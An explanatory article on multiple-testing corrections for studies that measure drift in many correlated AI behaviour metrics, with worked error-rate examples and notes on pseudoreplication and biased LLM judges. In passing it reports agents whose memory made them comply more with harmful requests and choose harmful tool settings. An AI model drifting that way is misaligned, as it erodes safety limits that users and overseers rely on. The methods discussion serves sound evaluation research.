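# Controlling false findings when many correlated AI behaviour metrics are tested for drift

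## What a drift study tests, and why its metrics move together

Value drift is a lasting change in the values, personality or limits that an AI agent shows in its behaviour. It has become a practical concern because many agents built on large language models (LLMs) now keep a memory of past work or keep learning after release, so after months of use an agent may not behave as it did when its developers tested it. Researchers who look for drift usually measure many behaviours at once, such as how strongly the agent endorses each of several dozen values, how it scores on personality traits, and how often it refuses each type of dangerous request.

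Testing many behaviours for drift creates a multiple testing problem. Every measurement of an agent varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. A researcher who tests one behaviour will seldom mistake this variation for drift, but one who tests forty has forty chances to do so. Statistical procedures can limit these false findings, but they all increase the chance of missing real changes. The choice of procedure also matters because measures of a single agent's behaviour tend to rise and fall together. Some procedures are guaranteed to limit false findings whatever the correlation, and others only under certain conditions.

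### The design of a drift study

In the simplest design, researchers measure an agent, let it accumulate memory and measure it again. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, did this with a coding agent that distils lessons from finished tasks. After three rounds of ordinary software work, the agent refused 54.4 percent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 percent. Most changes are much smaller, and a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for them, because the agent's answers would have varied a little even without new memory, and one agent's history may be unrepresentative.

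A better design, used as the example from here on, starts with twenty identical copies of an agent. Ten keep a memory, and the other ten, the controls, do not. All twenty answer the same questions on the first day, do several weeks of similar work, and then answer the questions again. For every behaviour, the researchers compare the average change in the copies with memory to the average change in the controls.

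*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) used a similar design but studied conversation among agents, not memory alone. In each run, eight copies of one model discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds. In the control runs, the agents received the same private briefs but never talked. Every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after the run. In one of the two scenarios, answers moved by an average of 1.68 points (summed over five traits) in the interacting runs and 0.76 points in the control runs. Nothing had happened to the control agents between the two questionnaires, but their answers moved because an LLM normally samples its words at random. When the researchers switched that randomness off, the control answers did not change. Without control runs, almost half of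 the movement in the interacting runs would have been noise mistaken for drift.

The right control runs depend on the question. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's private habits, such as impatience, affect the settings an agent chooses for professional tools when those habits are stored in its memory. It compared agents with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories of the habit. Relative to no memories, neutral memories pushed 5 to 12 percent of the critical settings in a harmful direction, and memories of the habit pushed 38 to 83 percent. Without the neutral-memory control, the effect of having any memories at all would have been attributed to the habit. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for prompt length, because memories also make the prompt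 longer, by replacing them with equally long padding. On a test of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o complied 37 percent of the time at the start, 51 percent with accumulated experience and 38 percent with the padding, so the increase came from the content of the memories.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A metric is one measured behaviour of the agent, such as its refusal rate in one category or its score on one value. A run is one independent copy of the agent that goes through the whole study, and runs are what researchers replicate and count. (Where agents interact, the whole group is one run: the eight agents that Zheng and colleagues put in conversation share a history, so they amount to one observation.)

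For each metric, the null hypothesis is the statement that the metric has not changed or, in a study with controls, that it has changed no more than in the control condition. A test turns the data into a p-value. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if it satisfies

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1

whenever the null hypothesis is true. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis at p ≤ 0.05 will therefore announce a change in an unchanged metric at most one time in twenty.

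In the budget study, for example, each scenario had eight interacting runs and five control runs. If interaction made no difference, the labels would be arbitrary, and there are 1,287 ways to label eight of the 13 runs "interacting" and the other five "control". In the first scenario, all eight interacting runs showed more drift than any control run. Only the actual labelling gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

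A one-sided test looks for change in one direction only, such as a fall in the refusal rate. A two-sided test looks for change in either direction, and its p-value is usually twice the smaller of the two one-sided p-values. Drift studies mostly need two-sided tests, because an agent can drift by starting to refuse harmless requests or by starting to grant harmful ones. A researcher who uses a one-sided test has to choose the direction before seeing the results.

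Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a given change is real. It grows with the size of the change and the number of runs, and it shrinks as the threshold becomes stricter, so corrections for multiple testing reduce it. With too few runs, power can be zero. A permutation test that compares three runs with three others has only 20 ways to assign the labels, and the most extreme assignment has an equally extreme opposite, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Zheng and colleagues ran one of their side experiments at this size and treated it as exploratory because no effect could have produced a p-value as low as 0.05.

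A non-significant test result does not show that a metric has stayed the same. To show that, a researcher has to test and reject the hypothesis that the metric moved by more than some margin. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, using a margin of five percentage points. They gave four models further training in mathematics and programming, then checked each on 15 aspects of alignment, for 60 combinations in all. After training on worked examples, 18 of the 60 had shifted, 32 were equivalent to the starting point and 10 were indeterminate. With ordinary significance tests, a reader could easily have counted those ten as "no drift".

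### How many tests recent studies run

The number of metrics can be large. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) scored agents on all 56 values in the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological inventory whose items include equality, social power and curiosity. Each value has ten yes-or-no questions, seven where "yes" endorses the value and three where "yes" rejects it. A second LLM rates every answer from 0 (an absolute no) to 10 (an absolute yes), and the value's score is the average of the ten ratings, with the three negative questions reverse-scored. The researchers used these scores to measure how far an agent's values follow those of other agents whose answers it reads. The effect varied widely. Among three example values, a one-point shift in the peers' score moved the agent's score by 0.98 points on one and by only 0.28 on another. The results are reported as 56 such slopes with confidence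 intervals, and picking out the most striking ones by eye is an informal kind of multiple testing.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, followed about 1,200 LLM personas with value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had about six one-on-one debates and kept a memory of earlier ones. A persona counted as having drifted if a judge model assessed its values differently over the whole history than over the first two conversations.

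| Model behind the personas | Drift, strict rule | Drift, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Rates this low are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would reclassify an unchanged persona. The paper puts more weight on its finding that, under the strict rule, more than half of the personas never expressed their assigned values. To explain that failure, it tests 15 persona features in each of three models, for a total of 45 tests. If no feature mattered, a threshold of 0.05 would still yield about two findings on average. The strongest result, that a persuasive style of speech goes with failure, has p below 0.001 in every model and would survive a Bonferroni correction for 45 tests. A link with cultural region in one model, at p = 0.041, is the kind of finding that 45 tests produce by chance.

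Several other studies do correct for the number of tests, in different ways. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 personas a personality questionnaire before and after each of 11 life events, such as divorce or retirement, with each of 11 models. With five traits, that makes 605 combinations of model, event and trait. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings, within each group of related tests. The memory study *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) applies Holm's procedure, which limits the chance of any false finding, to its preregistered groups of tests. It uses Benjamini-Hochberg for comparisons across models and reports raw p-values elsewhere.

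The choice can decide the conclusion. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of whether clearer wording in stored memories reduces disagreement between the models that read them, reports six tests with a smallest p-value of 0.010. That would count as a finding if it were the only test, but it misses the corrected threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and nothing in the study survives Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) reports 23 comparisons without correction, four of them with p-values below 0.05. One reason given is that Bonferroni assumes independent tests and these are correlated. That is mistaken, because the Bonferroni guarantee holds under any correlation.

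### Where the correlation comes from

For multiple testing, the correlation that matters is between the metrics' chance errors. Suppose one run happens to get an alarming request in its first week and stores a lesson about being careful. Its refusal rate may then rise in every category. If by chance two or three of the ten runs with memory do this, every refusal metric will seem to have drifted for the same accidental reason.

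Shared instruments produce the same effect. In ValueFlow, a single judge with one fixed prompt rates the answers to all 560 questions. Suppose the judge, or the agent's own phrasing, leans one point further towards "yes" on everything. Each value's score averages ten ratings, three of them inverted, so it rises by (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 points. All 56 scores rise together, although the agent endorses none of the values more than before. Using five regular and five inverted questions for each value would cancel this error. Errors in the system prompt, or in instructions that all questions share, can spread similarly.

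Metrics can also move together because of a common cause inside the agent. Zhao and colleagues found that experience from entirely harmless tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful ones, and for some models the increase covered more than ten risk categories. They attribute this to memories that record how to complete a task but contain little about when to decline. A single tendency to act rather than refuse thus moves a whole group of metrics. But metrics do not all move equally. In the fine-tuning experiments of Elcock and colleagues, changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, with about as many gains as losses. Metrics are probably better described as tight clusters with looser links between them than as the product of a single factor.

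Some metrics are negatively correlated, often because of how researchers define them. The agents in the budget study divided 100 percent among five items, so a gain for one item had to come from the others. One agent moved from 25/30/15/10/20 to 30/25/20/10/15. If k shares vary equally and all pairs have the same correlation, that correlation must be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five budget items. The same formula gives −0.11 for a forced ranking of ten values. Mutually exclusive categories have a similar constraint. Each persona in the study by Atif and colleagues ends in exactly one value profile, so when the share of Gemma personas with a traditional, survival-oriented profile grew from 10 to 39 percent, other profiles had to shrink. The share with balanced values fell from 20 to 7 percent.

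A more cautious agent refuses more harmful requests and completes fewer harmless ones, so these two metrics move in opposite directions. If one metric is the exact mirror image of another, their two-sided p-values are identical, because a two-sided test ignores direction. If both tests are one-sided in the same direction, a small p-value for one metric means a large one for the other. The choice of test, as well as the metrics, can therefore determine whether a study contains negative dependence.

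### A running example with 40 metrics

The procedures can be compared on one example, a study that tests 40 metrics in eight independent clusters of five. The five metrics in each cluster are identical, so they always have the same p-value. The two-sided p-values are as follows.

| Cluster | Metrics | p-value of each metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.0002 |
| B | 5 | 0.0013 |
| C | 5 | 0.004 |
| D | 5 | 0.012 |
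| E | 5 | 0.09 |
| F | 5 | 0.3 |
| G | 5 | 0.5 |
| H | 5 | 0.8 |

Real metrics are never identical, but the example uses this extreme case so that the arithmetic is exact and needs no assumptions about the strength or shape of the correlation. It doesn't specify which clusters have really drifted, since a researcher would not know either. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, clusters A to D are significant, so the study would report drift in 20 of its 40 metrics.

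Suppose that nothing has drifted and that each of the 40 metrics has exactly a 5 percent chance of a false finding at that threshold. The average number of false findings is then 40 × 0.05 = 2, regardless of how the metrics are correlated. Correlation does affect the chance of at least one false finding. That chance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent, if the metrics are independent. It falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent, if they form eight independent clusters of identical metrics, and to 5 percent if all 40 are identical.

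| Dependence among the 40 metrics | Average number of false findings | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 | 87% | 2.3 |
| Eight clusters of five | 2 | 34% | 5.9 |
| All identical | 2 | 5% | 40 |

When metrics are correlated, false findings occur less often but in larger groups. In the clustered study they always come in multiples of five. A reader who does not know about the clusters could take significant changes in five refusal categories as five pieces of evidence that support each other, when they may be one coincidence counted five times.

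## Familywise error rate and false discovery rate under correlation

Correlation changes the chance of at least one false finding but not the average number of false findings at a fixed threshold, so researchers have to decide what to limit. They can limit the familywise error rate, which is the chance of any false finding, or the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings among all the findings a study reports.

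### Definitions

Both error rates refer to a family, the set of null hypotheses over which researchers control errors together. In the running example, the family is all 40 metrics. Let R be the number of null hypotheses that the researchers reject, and V the number of those that are in fact true. The researchers know R but not V. The familywise error rate (FWER) is

FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

If a procedure keeps the FWER at or below 5 percent, at least 95 percent of studies that use it contain no false finding. Hemerik points out that this is not the same as being 95 percent sure of the findings in a study that reports any. For example, if no metric has drifted, any finding is false.

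A procedure has strong control if its limit on the error rate holds whichever null hypotheses are true, and weak control if the limit holds only when all of them are true. Weak control is of little use in a drift study. Suppose researchers test at 0.05 whether anything has changed and, if the result is significant, test each of 40 metrics at an uncorrected 0.05. When nothing has drifted, the first test is not significant 95 percent of the time and they stop there, so they have weak control. But if one metric has changed greatly, they will nearly always go on to test every metric. If the other 39 are unchanged and independent, the chance of at least one false finding is then 1 − 0.95³⁹, or 86 percent.

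The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of false findings in one study, V/R, which counts as zero if there are no findings. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value:

FDR = E(FDP).

The expectation is an average over imaginary repetitions of the whole study, with new runs and new chance errors each time.

When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the FWER. Every finding is then false, so the FDP is 1 if there are any findings and 0 otherwise, and its average is the chance of at least one finding. In all other cases the FDR is at most as large as the FWER, because the FDP is 0 when there are no false findings and at most 1 when there are some. A procedure that controls the FWER at 5 percent therefore also controls the FDR at 5 percent. A procedure that controls the FDR at 5 percent is only guaranteed to control the FWER at that level when every null hypothesis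 is true, which is called weak control. Once some changes are real, the FWER can be much larger than the FDR. For example, a study with 20 real findings and one false one counts as a full error towards the FWER, but its FDP is only 1/21, or 4.8 percent.

### One FDR, three patterns of error

Suppose 20 of the 40 metrics have drifted so clearly that their p-values are practically zero. The other 20 have not changed and are copies of one another. The researchers apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 percent. The procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/40, then rejects the hypothesis of no drift for the k metrics with the smallest p-values.

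The 20 drifted metrics always pass. The 20 copies share a single p-value, so they pass together or not at all. If they pass, k is 40 and the threshold is 0.05 × 40/40 = 0.05, and an unchanged metric has a 5 percent chance of a p-value that low. In 95 percent of studies, then, the researchers report 20 changes and all are real. In the other 5 percent they report 40, and half are false. The FDR is

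0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

The FDR is 2.5 percent, yet no single study has an FDP anywhere near 2.5 percent.

The FDR would be the same if the 20 unchanged metrics were independent. For independent tests, the FDR of Benjamini-Hochberg is the chosen level times the share of true null hypotheses, here 0.05 × 20/40 (*False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, 2025). But the number of false findings per study would be distributed quite differently. The chance of no false finding would be 0.95 × 0.975¹⁹, or 59 percent, from a formula in Roquain and Villers (2010), *Exact calculations for false discovery proportion with application to least favorable configurations*. Another 31 percent of studies would have one false finding, 8 percent would have two and 2 percent would have more.

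The same calculation works for an intermediate case in which the unchanged metrics form four independent clusters of five, like half of the metrics in the running example.

| Dependence among the 20 unchanged metrics | Studies with no false finding | Average FDP when there is at least one | Studies with an FDP above 10% | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 59% | 6% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Four clusters of five | 88% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
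| All identical | 95% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

Stronger correlation makes false findings less frequent, but a study that has any tends to have more of them. The standard deviation of the FDP rises from 3.4 percentage points in the first row to 6.9 in the second and 10.9 in the third. But the chance of an FDP above 10 percent is highest in the second row, where any one of four clusters can by chance add five false findings to the 20 real ones.

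The average number of false findings also changes, from 0.5 in the first row to 1 in the last. It would stay the same at a fixed threshold, but Benjamini-Hochberg loosens its threshold as the number of small p-values grows, so when correlated metrics produce small p-values together, each is more likely to pass. The contrast is greater when nothing has drifted, a case that MIT's lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015) work through. For 40 identical metrics, the average is two false findings per study, the same as with no correction, compared with at most about 0.1 for independent metrics. The FDR is 5 percent in both cases. The notes recommend guarding against excessive correlation among the true null hypotheses even where the FDR guarantee formally holds.

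### Reading an FDR guarantee

An FDR of 5 percent limits the average proportion of false findings over repeated studies, but readers often take it to mean that at most 5 percent of the findings in front of them are false. Careful authors can unintentionally encourage this misreading. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most attractive, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 other statements. For every ladder, they tested whether a version's position helps predict the model's choices, and they applied Benjamini-Hochberg to each model's 100 p-values. About 95 percent of the ladders passed.

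They explain the correction by writing that, among a model's significant ladders, "we expect at most 5% to be false discoveries on average". This is correct for an average over repetitions of the experiment. But the sentence is about one model's ladders, so a reader could easily conclude that at most five of that model's 95 significant ladders are false. The procedure sets no such limit. All the ladders are compared with the same 30 statements, so their chance errors may well be shared. If they are, most models would have fewer false ladders than the average and a few would have many more. This matters little in the paper, which uses a different main measure of coherence, but it matters more in a drift study, where the list of changed metrics is the main result.

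### How much correlation widens the spread

The effect of correlation is easiest to see at a fixed threshold t. If m metrics are unchanged and each has exactly a chance t of a false finding, the number of false findings has variance

Var(V) = m t(1 − t) × [1 + (m − 1)r],

where r is the average correlation between false findings on two different metrics. If the metrics are independent, r is zero and the bracket disappears. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, warned that this simpler formula is inadequate for dependent tests: the expected number of false discoveries is easy to obtain, but dependence greatly affects the variance.

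For 40 unchanged metrics tested at a threshold of 0.05, the number of false findings has a standard deviation of 1.4 if all the metrics are independent. If they instead form eight clusters of five identical metrics, each metric matches four of the other 39, so r is 4/39, or about 0.1. The formula multiplies r by 39, so even this small correlation makes the variance five times as large and raises the standard deviation to 3.1. If all 40 metrics are identical, the standard deviation is 8.7.

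*Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the statistician Bradley Efron's 2007 work on how correlation affects the distribution of test statistics. Over many studies, the statistics of unchanged metrics follow their theoretical bell curve. Within one study, correlated errors can shift them all to one side, or make them more or less spread out than the theory predicts. When they are more spread out, more of them cross the threshold, and a procedure based on the theoretical curve does not account for this. Efron proposed estimating the curve from the study's own data.

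Zheng, Li and their co-authors prove that researchers could keep the FDP itself below 5 percent every time, under any dependence, if they knew how the statistics of the true null hypotheses were distributed in their particular study. In practice, researchers have to estimate that distribution. The paper's method does this by splitting the data to obtain at least three statistics per hypothesis, and its guarantee is approximate, for large numbers of tests. The method suits gene-expression data with thousands of genes. Forty metrics in eight clusters contain too few independent values for a good estimate, and splitting ten runs three ways would leave three or four runs in each part.

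More metrics might seem to help, since averages over many tests are usually stable. Delattre and Roquain (2011), in *On the false discovery proportion convergence under Gaussian equi-correlation*, examined when this works for Benjamini-Hochberg. In their model the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation ρ. If ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of metrics m grows, the FDP settles at the chosen level times the share of true null hypotheses. Its typical distance from that value shrinks in proportion to

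1/√min(m, 1/ρ).

When metrics are independent, the predictability of the FDP depends only on m and improves with every additional metric. When they are correlated, the improvement largely stops once m passes 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1 that is about ten metrics, although the result is asymptotic and gives only a rough guide for small studies. If ρ stays fixed as m grows, the chance that the FDP exceeds its expected limit by some fixed margin does not fall to zero.

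Delattre and Roquain conclude that researchers should use Benjamini-Hochberg with care when the correlation ρ is large compared to 1/m. For 40 metrics, 1/m is 0.025, and behaviours of one agent that share a memory, a judge and a system prompt will probably be more correlated than that. They also show that subtracting the average statistic from each statistic would remove the shared error, but only if one already knows the correlation, the effect size and the share of true null hypotheses.

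### Limiting the FDP in a single study

Researchers who want a limit on the false findings in one study can control the false discovery exceedance instead. They choose a tolerable share γ and require that

P(FDP > γ) ≤ α.

With γ at 10 percent and α at 5 percent, at most 10 percent of the findings are false in at least 95 percent of studies. Setting γ to zero gives the FWER again. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5 percent does not always meet this requirement. With the four unchanged clusters, 12 percent of studies had an FDP above 10 percent.

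Hemerik describes a procedure by Lehmann and Romano that does. It goes through the p-values from the smallest upwards, compares the ith to

(⌊γi⌋ + 1)α / (m + ⌊γi⌋ + 1 − i),

and stops at the first one above its threshold. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so ⌊γi⌋ is the number of false findings that a list of i can contain without breaking the limit. The procedure needs a condition on the dependence. One sufficient condition is that the p-values of unchanged metrics remain valid whatever the p-values of the changed ones turn out to be. This holds in the running example, where the clusters are independent and each has drifted as a whole or not at all.

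At γ = 10 percent, cluster A passes easily. The sixth p-value, the first from cluster B, is 0.0013, which is below its threshold of 0.05/35, or 0.0014. The eleventh, from cluster C, is 0.004, which is above its threshold of 0.1/31, or 0.0032. The researchers therefore report ten metrics. At γ = 20 percent, cluster C also passes and they report 15. A version of the procedure that is valid under any dependence divides the thresholds by 2.3 at γ = 10 percent and by 2.8 at γ = 20 percent. Under that version, they report only the five metrics in cluster A at either setting.

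Exceedance control tends to gain little over strict FWER control in studies of this size, because a 10 percent limit on false findings allows none in a list shorter than ten. Hemerik tested 31 predictors of house prices and found ten significant with Bonferroni. Exceedance control also found ten with γ at 10 percent, and 12 with γ at 20 percent.

### Which claim each error rate supports

A researcher who wants to say that one particular refusal category has drifted needs FWER control, because an FDR guarantee applies only to the list of findings as a whole. *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026) describes how marginal findings can "hitchhike" into the results alongside strong ones. In the example with 20 obvious changes and 20 unchanged copies, the obvious changes loosen the threshold so much that each copy has a 5 percent chance of a false finding, the same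 as with no correction.

Picking findings from the list can be even more misleading. Suppose that the 20 drifted metrics measure writing style and the 20 unchanged ones are independent refusal categories. The FDR is 2.5 percent, but 41 percent of studies will falsely report a change in at least one refusal category. An FDR of 2.5 percent therefore gives almost no protection to someone who reads only the refusal results. With FWER control at 5 percent, all the findings are real in at least 95 percent of studies, so a reader can pick any of them and keep the same protection.

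The main objection to FWER control is that it reduces power. With a normally distributed statistic, a change that a single test at 0.05 would detect 80 percent of the time is detected only about a third of the time at 0.05/40. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, it is hard to control the FWER and still detect much, and some studies do not need such a strict guarantee. If a drug appears to improve several outcomes and one of them is a false finding, the drug may still be worth having. In safety work, a missed change can also do more damage than a false alarm, because a less safe agent stays in use.

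The objection to FWER control is weaker when a decision depends on a single metric. A developer who withdraws an agent because it seems to have started helping with weapons requests needs that finding to be right, even if 19 findings about other behaviours are correct. Some of the lost power is also due to the Bonferroni correction rather than to FWER control itself. When metrics are strongly positively correlated, Bonferroni keeps the actual FWER far below its limit, so methods that account for the correlation can use a looser threshold.

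FDR control suits the claim that most of the metrics on a list have drifted. The claim fails if the FDP is 50 percent or more, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is at most FDR/0.5. An FDR of 5 percent therefore means that most of the findings are real in at least 90 percent of studies, whatever the correlation, provided the procedure controls the FDR. The example with identical copies reaches this bound exactly, with an FDR of 2.5 percent and half of the findings false in 5 percent of studies. This guarantee is good enough for screening, where researchers use the list to choose metrics for a second study with new runs and a false lead only means some extra measurement. If they intend to publish the list as a result, exceedance control is closer to what most readers will assume.

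A global test is enough to support the claim that something has drifted. Its null hypothesis is that none of the 40 metrics has changed. As a single test, it needs no further correction, and it can detect many small changes together, even when none is significant individually. It cannot identify which metric changed, so it works best as a routine alarm that prompts closer measurement.

Correlation also affects global tests. Fisher's method, a popular one, adds up the logarithms of the p-values and compares the total to what independent tests would produce. When nothing has drifted, Fisher's method at a nominal 5 percent gives a false alarm in 20 percent of studies if the 40 metrics form eight clusters of five, and in 28 percent if all 40 are identical. A simple alternative, valid under any correlation, is to reject the global null hypothesis when the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/40, or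 0.00125. In the running example the smallest p-value is 0.0002, so the researchers can say that something has drifted.

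## Getting valid p-values from runs, prompts and automated judges

Every multiple-testing procedure starts from p-values or resampled test statistics and assumes they are valid. If an unchanged metric gets a p-value below 0.001 far more often than one time in a thousand, correcting for 40 tests won't prevent the extra false findings.

Each p-value stays valid when metrics are correlated, for example when refusals in five categories rise together, and many procedures can handle this correlation. Correlation between observations of the same metric is more damaging. A test compares the observed change with its standard error, the typical size of the chance error. If the test treats fifty related answers as independent, both the standard error and the p-value will be too small. Automated judges add a separate problem because their errors can bias a score in one direction, no matter how many answers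 they rate.

### Many answers from one run

Suppose each run in the example design answers 50 questions per metric. Ten runs with memory then produce 500 answers, but treating these as 500 independent observations would be a mistake because all 50 answers from a run depend on the same memory. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and so has a million observations of one experimental unit.

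Correlation between the answers in a run multiplies the variance of their average by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers and r is the correlation between any two of them. This is the same factor by which correlated metrics increase the variance of the number of false findings. With 50 answers and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 5.9 times as large as it would be for independent answers, and the standard error is 2.4 times as large.

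The same thing happens when questions come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the naive standard error with a clustered one, which accounts for correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where each maths question appears in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

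*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates yes-or-no scores for 250 groups of questions, with 30 repetitions in each of three settings. The clustered standard errors were on average about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones. The last two columns below show how this difference would affect a test with a normally distributed statistic.

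| Questions per group | Share of variance between groups | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | False findings at 0.05 | False findings at 0.00125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 30% | 1.4 | 16% | 2.1% |
| 8–16 | 50% | 1.6 | 22% | 4.4% |
| 8–24 | 60% | 2.1 | 35% | 12% |

The variance shares are on an underlying log-odds scale, and the yes-or-no scores themselves are less correlated. In the last row, p-values for unchanged metrics fall below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125 about 100 times as often as they should. If the metrics form eight independent clusters, as in the running example, the chance of at least one false finding is 65 percent instead of at most 5 percent.

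More questions per run can't replace more runs, because runs can differ greatly. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) repeated one training update with five random seeds for agents that operate a computer, and the agents made a particular click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. An earlier draft had relied on a single run with no such clicks in 14 attempts. The usual 95 percent interval for 0 out of 14 has an upper limit of 0.23, so it would have excluded the rates of the other four seeds.

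### Successive checkpoints of one run

When researchers measure an agent every day for a month, the 30 scores from each run are not independent. The agent's memory on Wednesday contains nearly everything it contained on Tuesday, so an unusual lesson stored in the first week can affect every later score. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation decreases geometrically with the time between scores, the average of 30 daily scores is about as precise as the average of four independent ones.

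In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned imaginary laws to US states and tested their "effects" on women's wages over many years. The design resembles a drift study with controls, but uses states instead of runs. With conventional standard errors, which ignore correlation over time, up to 45 percent of the imaginary laws appeared to have a significant effect at the 5 percent level.

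One remedy was to collapse each state's series into one period before the law and one after. Bertrand and colleagues found that a version of this works well even with few states, whereas two corrections based on large-sample approximations need a moderate number. They also recommend comparing the real law's effect with the distribution of effects for placebo laws, which works at any sample size. The permutation tests in the budget study use the same logic.

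Researchers with daily scores may also be tempted to test every day and stop at the first significant result. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a test at the 5 percent level after each new observation to streams in which nothing changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams on one dataset and 67 percent on another. An alternative built on e-values, statistics that allow checks at any time, raised a false alarm in 3 percent of streams on the first dataset. Researchers who use ordinary p-values have to set the final day in advance.

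### Errors of automated judges

Most drift studies use an LLM judge to rate answers, since few researchers can afford human ratings for every transcript. They usually check the judge against human ratings on a small sample, report high agreement and then run their tests on the judge's scores.

High agreement between judge and humans does not make those tests valid. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons in which the true scores did not differ but the judge had biases, such as a preference for longer answers. On rating scales from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to the nominal 5 percent only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no ratings, more agreement did reduce the risk, but the false-positive rate was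 still about 37 percent at a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81.

A plausible reason for the peak at high agreement is that random errors both lower a judge's agreement with humans and hide any bias it has. With fewer random errors, agreement rises and a test can more easily detect the remaining bias. The test then reports a difference that exists only in the judge's ratings. In simulations where the judge had no bias, the false-positive rate stayed at 5 percent.

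Multiplicity corrections do not repair p-values that are already wrong, as an example with real data shows. Arawjo had a panel of six LLMs rate 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had given the topics nearly equal average scores, and the panel's agreement with the raters was 0.66, which counts as "substantial". Tests on the panel's scores nevertheless found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairwise comparisons were significant after Holm's correction. With the trained raters' scores for all the essays, the p-value was 0.47.

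### When the judge's error changes over time

A judge with a constant error does little harm in a drift study, because the error cancels when researchers subtract the early score from the late one. An error that differs between early and late transcripts doesn't cancel, so it can be mistaken for drift.

A change in the judge can cause this. Li rescored about 1,500 assistant replies and 1,500 summaries after switching from one Gemini model to a newer one, as might happen in an unannounced update. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on eight of nine criteria. Giving the original model a stricter prompt lowered average scores on eight of the nine by 0.04 to 0.23. In a before-and-after study, either change would look like simultaneous drift on nearly every criterion.

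Researchers can avoid this by storing all transcripts and scoring them together at the end, in random order, with one version of the judge. If they need scores as they go, they can follow Li's method and have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-rated answers. Because the answers are fixed, a shift in their scores can only come from the judge. The set has to be large enough. With 200 answers, rescored often, the method detected the switch of model in 60 of 60 trials on the assistant replies, but with 50 answers, rescored less often, it detected the switch in only four.

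Neither precaution helps if the judge stays the same and the agent's style changes. Suppose an agent truly refuses 80 percent of harmful requests on both days. On the first day its refusals are blunt, and the judge recognises 95 percent of them. After weeks of work the agent wraps its refusals in polite explanations, and the judge recognises only 85 percent. If the judge also mistakes 10 percent of compliant answers for refusals on both days, the measured refusal rates are

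early: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78 percent

late: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 70 percent.

The refusal rate seems to have fallen by eight points. The same apparent drop occurs in every refusal category where the style has changed, so a researcher may see ten categories fall together. Control runs remove the error only if their style changes in the same way, which is unlikely if the memory causes the change.

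Larger studies make this problem worse. Suppose the judge's error shifts the measured change in a metric by one between-run standard deviation. With ten runs per group, the metric has roughly a 16 percent chance of being significant at the Bonferroni threshold for 40 metrics. With 40 runs per group, the chance is about 89 percent. Stricter thresholds only delay the false finding, because the shift in the judge's scores is real and becomes significant with enough runs, even if the agent's behaviour has not changed.

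### Prediction-powered inference

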